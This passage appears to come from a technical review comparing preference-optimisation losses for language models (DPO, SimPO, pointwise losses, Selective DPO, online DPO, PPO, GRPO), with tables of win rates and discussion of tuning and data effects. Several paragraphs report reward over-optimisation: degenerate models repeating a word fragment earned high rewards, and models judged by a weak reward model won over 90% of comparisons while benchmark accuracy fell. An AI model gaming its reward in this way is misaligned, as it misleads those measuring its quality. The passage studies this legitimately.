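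where $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are again the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. In the earlier worked pair, with β = 0.1, the preferred answer's log-probability rose by 3 and the rejected answer's fell by 5, which gives an APO-Zero loss of −0.197. If they had fallen by 2 and 10 instead, the DPO loss would be the same, but the APO-Zero loss would rise to −0.181. Pointwise losses therefore discourage likelihood displacement directly.

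Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat prompts with a model as judge. The supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model won 2.6% of its comparisons.

| Pairwise loss | Win rate | Pointwise loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | APO-Zero | 17.3% |
| ORPO | 20.9% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
| IPO | 19.1% | NCA | 15.1% |
| DPO | 19.0% | ASFT | 13.5% |

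Each score is uncertain by up to 2 points either way, so the four pairwise methods are hard to tell apart. However, their average differs from that of the other four methods by nearly 5 points. A permutation test compared this difference with those from all 70 ways of dividing the eight methods into two groups of four. On every measure for this model, the four pairwise methods took the top four places, so the real grouping gave the largest difference (p = 1/70, or 0.014).

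With Mistral 7B, every pairwise method also beat every pointwise one on all three chat measures. On mathematics with Qwen 2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, pairwise methods matched or exceeded pointwise ones. The advantage did not depend on one lucky setting per method. When the results from each method's three best settings for the 8-billion-parameter model were averaged, every pairwise method still scored higher than the pointwise ones on AlpacaEval.

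With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the results on UltraFeedback were mixed. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, and ASFT won 87.2%. The standard error of each win rate is about 1.3 points with 500 summaries per method, so the seven are practically tied.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity. Even when a model already ranks a pair correctly, a pointwise loss keeps pushing the two scores towards fixed signs, which can shift the average score of all answers to that prompt. A pairwise loss doesn't do this, so the model can use more capacity on difficult pairs. On easy tasks the model has enough capacity for both, and on very hard ones it has too little for either, which would explain why the groups differ only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. This explanation is still a hypothesis.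 The evidence that the groups differ is stronger, although eight methods are a small sample and Cal-DPO contains a pairwise term as well as pointwise ones.

SimPO's advantage over DPO looks smaller in the retests than the 3.8 to 6.4 points that Meng and colleagues reported on AlpacaEval 2. In this retest, SimPO led DPO by 2.5 points on ArenaHard and 0.4 on summaries, and its best run in the Phi-3 test was 3 points ahead. SimPO came out ahead each time, but none of these three leads is clearly larger than chance could produce.

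### Seventeen algorithms on small models

The largest and broadest comparison provides less evidence about ordinary DPO. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms, including several reinforcement learning methods, in more than 3,500 runs. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models to write Reddit summaries and to answer prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data. They scored the summaries with either a reward model or a rule that measured overlap with a reference summary and penalised length.

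Each algorithm had 27 combinations of settings, made from three values each for the learning rate, the weight on a KL penalty and one setting specific to the algorithm. The best runs were chosen by reward and by overlap with reference texts. A 7-billion-parameter model then compared 200 answers from each of these runs with the SFT model's answers.

| Method | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, dialogue |
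|---|---|---|
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline (reinforcement learning) | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

The standard error of each win rate is about 3.3 points, so the top methods for summaries are hard to rank. IPO's drop from 69% to 51% is too large to be due to chance, and it shows how much a ranking can depend on the dataset. Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at about 70%. If its errors had been random and equally common here, no method could have won more than 70% of comparisons, yet GRPO won 75%. The judge must either have been more accurate on these answers or have made errors that favoured the trained models.

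Most algorithms did best at the lowest learning rate tested, 1 × 10⁻⁷, and DPO did so in all three conditions. An even lower rate might have worked better. The paper suggests that a low learning rate and a strong KL penalty are alternative ways to restrain a model, and that using both may restrain it too much. DPO doesn't fit this explanation well, because its best runs in two of the three conditions combined the lowest learning rate with the strongest penalty tested.

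Their version of DPO also differed from the usual one because it collected new preferences during training instead of relying on a fixed set of pairs. They list β values of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 for DPO, and 0 worked best for summaries. In the standard loss, β = 0 would remove the gradient and the model would learn nothing, so this β must control something else. They describe it as a weight for staying close to the SFT model.

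Some broken models also earned high rewards. They gave the same output again and again, and one summary printed in the paper consists of a single word fragment repeated dozens of times. The paper reports win rates only for each method's best of 27 runs, so the ranking doesn't show how often a reasonable choice of settings fails.

### How an untuned baseline produces a false gain

A new method can appear better than DPO only because it was run more times. Suppose the two methods are equally good, their settings make no difference, and scores vary only with the seed, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a researcher runs DPO once and reports the best of five runs of the new method, the new method will appear 2.3 points better on average. With the best of 27 runs, the false gain rises to about 4 points. This can happen without any dishonesty, because most people tune a model by trying several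 settings and keeping the best.

Mahadik and colleagues showed with their Qwen3 grids that settings usually matter, so a new method identical to DPO could look far superior if its developers tuned it carefully but ran DPO with settings borrowed from another model or dataset.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found that a method can score much worse when it is untuned. ASFT normally has no β, which is equivalent to fixing it at 1. Adding β and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on summaries by 43.4 points, from more than 40 points below DPO's to within 4 points of it. ORPO scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 when they trained it in one stage, compared with 23.4% for DPO after SFT. When they gave ORPO a separate SFT stage and removed the SFT term from its loss, it scored 24.1%.

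Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper has a similar effect. The earlier group may have used different software, a different version of the judge or a less thorough hyperparameter search, and readers can't tell how much of the gap between the methods comes from those differences.

A fairer comparison gives every method the same number of tuning runs, chooses the settings on one set of prompts, then retrains the chosen versions with fresh seeds and tests them on new prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the usual 5% significance threshold, each method needs about five runs if the standard deviation across seeds is 1 point, and just over 20 if it is 2.27 points.

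## Does better or fresher data help more than a different loss?

Switching between well-tuned losses usually changes results by a few points. In experiments that kept the DPO loss, changing the data has often made a larger difference, especially when the model generated new answers during training. Choosing better pairs from a fixed dataset can also help, although some of that gain may come from training for fewer steps.

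### Dropping the hardest pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that some preference pairs are too difficult for a given model to learn from. They measure difficulty by the training step after which the reward margin on a held-out pair stays above 0.4. Across 40 runs (four models, each trained on ten subsets), models learned 300 test pairs in much the same order.

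Finding that step requires constant testing, so they use validation loss as a faster measure. They split the dataset in half, train a DPO model on each half, and compute each model's loss on the half it wasn't trained on. They do this for three random splits and average the three losses for each pair. This average correlates with the slower measure at 0.92 to 0.93.

Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on the pairs with the lowest losses. On UltraFeedback it keeps the easiest half.

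| | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 15.1% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| ArenaHard | 10.4% | 17.0% | 15.9% | 24.1% |
| GSM8K | 30.4% | 14.5% | 54.8% | 48.8% |

The chat scores for DPO come from Meng and colleagues' SimPO paper, so differences in training may account for some of the gap. A fairer test used four models, three seeds and the learning rate that worked best for ordinary DPO. Including the difficult half of UltraFeedback lowered the win rate by 9.4 points on average, as judged by a reward model. Training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as ordering them from easy to hard, so the gain came from leaving out the difficult pairs.

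If these pairs exceed a model's capacity, larger models should handle more of them. Gao, Li and colleagues tested this with Qwen 2.5 on a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs. The best share of pairs to keep was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion.

Using half the pairs also halves the number of training steps, and a shorter run could do better because it reduces over-optimisation. But changing the learning rate for Mistral neither reduced nor delayed the decline on difficult pairs, which is some evidence against that explanation.

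Wrong labels are another possible cause. Swapping the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs did not prevent the decline. This rules out nearly all of those labels being wrong, but many could still have been. If 30% had been wrong, swapping every label would have left 70% wrong. A better test swapped only the labels that a reward model disagreed with. This raised the length-adjusted win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama, far less than dropping the difficult half of the pairs did.

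Examples from the smaller dataset suggest that high loss picks out both difficult tasks with correct labels and pairs that are mislabelled. Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, the labels were correct, but the tasks included adding very large numbers and translating Japanese into Filipino. Among the very hardest pairs, some labels were plainly wrong. For example, one prompt asked only for punctuation, but the "preferred" answer added a long description of a ferry route.

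Dropping difficult pairs hurts the model if they teach something it needs. Mistral's score on GSM8K more than halved, partly because the model stopped using the required answer format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%. The filter also favours longer answers, and scoring the pairs takes six half-size DPO runs, or about three full runs. Razin and colleagues' CHES filter takes less compute because it needs no extra training, but it targets pairs with similar answers, not difficult ones.

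### Choosing prompts by preference variance

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts whose possible answers differ clearly in quality. The starting model writes several answers to each prompt, five in their analysis of the data, and a reward model scores them. The Bradley-Terry formula turns each difference in score into a probability $\hat p_{ij}$ that answer $i$ beats answer $j$. With $n$ answers, the preference variance is

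$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(\hat p_{ij} - \tfrac12\right)^2$$

Two answers whose scores differ by 0.2 contribute about 0.0025, and two whose scores differ by 3 contribute about 0.20. The maximum is 0.25.

The paper proves that a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. However, the variance in this theorem is based on the model's own implied rewards, which are all zero when training begins. Taken literally, the theorem would make the gradient zero at that point, but DPO gives every labelled pair a weight of 0.5. A second theorem uses the reward model's scores instead, but adds an error term that exceeds the largest possible variance once those scores differ from the implied rewards by more than 0.125 on any answer. The case for the method therefore depends on its experiments.

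Guo and colleagues compared training two models on the highest-variance half of the prompts, a random half and the lowest-variance half. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
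| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

All three halves have the same number of prompts, so the number of steps can't explain the differences. High-variance prompts beat random selection by 0.2 to 3.4 points. Some of these gains are small enough to be evaluation noise, but their consistency makes them more convincing together than any one is alone. High-variance prompts also beat prompts chosen for the largest gap between any two answers, by 0.4 to 2.1 points in six comparisons.

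The most striking result came from UltraFeedback with its original labels, where training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. However, both runs made two passes over their data, so the smaller one took only about 380 steps. The paper also compares it with the best checkpoint of the full run, but the first checkpoint was at 2,000 steps. Training on a random 10% would have shown how much of the gain came from selecting prompts and how much from training for fewer steps.

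### How online and iterative DPO work

Stored answers become less representative of the model's output as the model changes, however well the pairs were chosen. In the earlier three-answer example, a model could move 90% of its probability to an answer that appeared in no pair without raising the DPO loss. If that model wrote eight new answers to the same prompt, they would have a 57% chance of including both that answer and the one people had preferred. A judge could then compare the two, and DPO could correct the mistake.

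Online DPO builds this into training:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Have the current model write several answers to each.
3. Score the answers with a reward model, or another judge, and pair the best with the worst.
4. Make one DPO update on those pairs, then return to the first step with the updated model.

Iterative DPO works in longer rounds. The model writes answers to the whole set of prompts, trains on the resulting pairs, and only then writes new ones.

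In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model that writes the answers receives the latest weights. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on chat prompts with a reward model and, separately, on mathematics problems with an automatic answer checker. They also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for its prompt. The first two columns of scores are length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates from two judges.

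| Training | Updates between refreshes | Chat, GPT-4 judge | Chat, GPT-4o judge | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3% | 21.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.2% | 38.3% | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | not reported | not reported | 58.9% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6% | 59.4% | 57.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7% | 60.7% | not reported |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1% | 60.1% | 58.7% |
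| GRPO | 1 | 75.2% | 55.0% | 58.1% |

The offline answers also came from the starting model, so this comparison isolates the effect of how fresh the answers were. Fresh answers added 22 to 30 points on chat, depending on the judge, and 5 on mathematics. Switching from online DPO to GRPO changed the chat score by 5 to 8 points and the mathematics score by less than one. These results come from one starting model, and the reported errors don't include variation between training seeds. However, the chat gain from fresh answers is far larger than the seed effects described earlier.

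On mathematics, refreshing the data every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after each one, and less frequent refreshes make it easier to generate answers in parallel. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes training on soft labels from a separate preference model to narrow the gap between offline and iterative alignment without repeated generation.

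Xu and colleagues found that a mismatch between the data and the starting model can substantially hurt DPO's performance on a safety task. They trained Llama 2 7B on stored pairs from SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time. First running SFT on the dataset's safe answers raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. Iterative DPO reached 86.7% after one round and 99.9% after three, but its answers remained much less helpful than those from PPO, which were safe 99.5% of the time.

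### Errors that carry over between rounds

In many versions of iterative DPO, the model from one round becomes the reference model for the next. Each round then allows the model to move further from the original. If the rewards stay the same and every round reaches its ideal solution, then after $k$ rounds the model is

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Three rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have the same ideal solution as one round at β = 0.033. Any consistent error in the rewards grows along with the useful signal.

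In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) tested three rounds of training with Llama 3.2 3B on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They labelled each new set of pairs with a reward model, then swapped each label with probability $p$. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model's answers to the SFT model's. The last column shows their own method after three rounds.

| Labels swapped, $p$ | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 | DPO, round 3 | TPMM-DPO, round 3 |
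|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

The fall from 49.2% to 42.8% in the last row is expected, because at $p$ = 70% most labels favour the worse answer and a model that learns from them should get worse. At 50% the labels carry no information. The rows for 10% and 30% are more realistic, and there the drop in the third round was about 2 points, which could be chance with 1,000 test prompts. Prompts outside the training data give stronger evidence of a decline. With 10% of labels swapped, the win rate on UltraFeedback prompts fell from 57.4% after the second round to 51.1% after the third.

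TPMM-DPO tries to prevent this decline by changing the reference model. After each round, it takes a weighted average of the parameters of all the models so far:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\theta^{(t)}, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

The method freezes the models and learns only the weights $\alpha_t$, choosing them so that the merged model favours the preferred answers. An extra term prevents any one model from receiving all the weight. The merged model then serves as the reference for the next round, which keeps training closer to the earlier models.

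Merging models added 6.9 points in the third round with clean labels, 8.7 with 10% of labels swapped and 5.7 with 30% swapped. Since the gain is nearly as large without noise, the method probably limits over-optimisation in general instead of correcting wrong labels. At 10% noise, merging with learned weights scored 68.4%, compared with 65.9% for rDPO, a loss that corrects for a known flip rate, and 63.7% for a simple average of the models. TPMM-DPO scored 63.0% without its extra term, so the method adds another setting that matters. All these results come from one 3-billion-parameter model.

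### Random selection in online DPO

Even if choosing prompts helps with stored data, it may not help online. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues compared random selection with active preference learning in four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The active method first picks the prompts on which the model's answers are most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. It gave no consistent advantage in win rate and made each cycle of selection and training about 20 times slower. They suggest that the model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well.

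The quality of the judge mattered more than the freshness of the answers, because fresh answers don't help if the judge rewards the wrong things. When the judge was a small, weak reward model that both labelled the pairs and measured the win rate, some models won over 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

Active selection did make one fragile model more reliable. In harmlessness training with the same weak judge, Gemma 2B lost an average of 12.4 points of benchmark accuracy with random selection (standard deviation 14.1) and 0.4 points with active selection (standard deviation 0.8). The spread with random selection was large because the model collapsed on some seeds but not others. The effect was much smaller in two stronger base models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, so other ways of choosing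 pairs might do better.

### Does reinforcement learning avoid the problem?

PPO trains on fresh answers, and its KL penalty protects it from failures like the one in the three-answer example. But it depends on a reward model and has more hyperparameters than DPO.

In an early comparison from 2024, Xu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B for dialogue and the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama for programming. A separate reward model scored the dialogue answers. On the programming benchmarks APPS and CodeContests, a program counted as correct if it passed hidden test cases.

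| | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, reward score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

GPT-4 preferred PPO's dialogue answers to DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. It also preferred PPO's answers to iterative DPO's, by 36% to 28%. On CodeContests, the DPO model wrote many meaningless snippets and fell far below the SFT model. This collapse may reflect poor settings as much as a limit of DPO, and the researchers had put considerable effort into improving PPO.

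That effort shows how much PPO depends on its own settings. With a batch size of 64, a basic version of PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half the SFT model's score. Someone who had tried only this version would have concluded that PPO was the fragile method. Normalising the advantages, which measure how much better an answer did than expected, raised the score to 38.1%. Larger batches brought it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the trained one brought it to 44.4%.

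In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller advantage for PPO in a broader test. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with both methods on five datasets and evaluated it on 11 benchmarks. DPO trained on the same preference pairs as PPO's reward model. PPO's average benchmark score was higher with every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points (0.7 on average). It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 2.3 higher on safety, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness.

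The choice of dataset mattered more. With DPO, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, while the SFT model scored 56.8. Fourteen options will naturally have a wider range than two, but even among the five datasets in the PPO comparison, DPO's scores differed by 6.3 points. Dataset size explained little of the variation. HelpSteer, with about 9,000 pairs, did as well as Anthropic's dialogue data, with about 159,000. Training on Chatbot Arena votes gave the worst results, cutting the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Labels also mattered when the answers stayed the same. On UltraFeedback, averaging separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness gave 61.0, compared with 60.3 for a single overall rating.

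Later experiments suggest that much of PPO's early advantage came from fresh answers. In Lanchantin and colleagues' tests, online DPO matched GRPO on mathematics and beat it on most chat measures, and both did far better than offline DPO. Li retested post-training methods, including a reinforcement learning method, and found almost no difference between them on MATH. But reinforcement learning still has an edge in some settings. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models to reason at length before answering chat prompts. GRPO gave better overall results than PPO or a version of DPO that used the model's own answers.

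Errors in the reward model affect all of these methods, and a reward model that scores better on its own tests doesn't reliably produce a better chatbot. When Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on a larger mix of data, its score on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank answers, rose from 61.0 to 79.8, but the average score after PPO fell from 62.2 to 61.6. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone raised accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 58%, but raised the overall average by only 0.6 points. It also worked well with a weaker KL penalty than the smaller model needed, so a better reward model may make PPO easier to tune. With longer training, AlpacaEval scores kept improving while GSM8K and instruction-following scores fell, much like over-optimisation in DPO.
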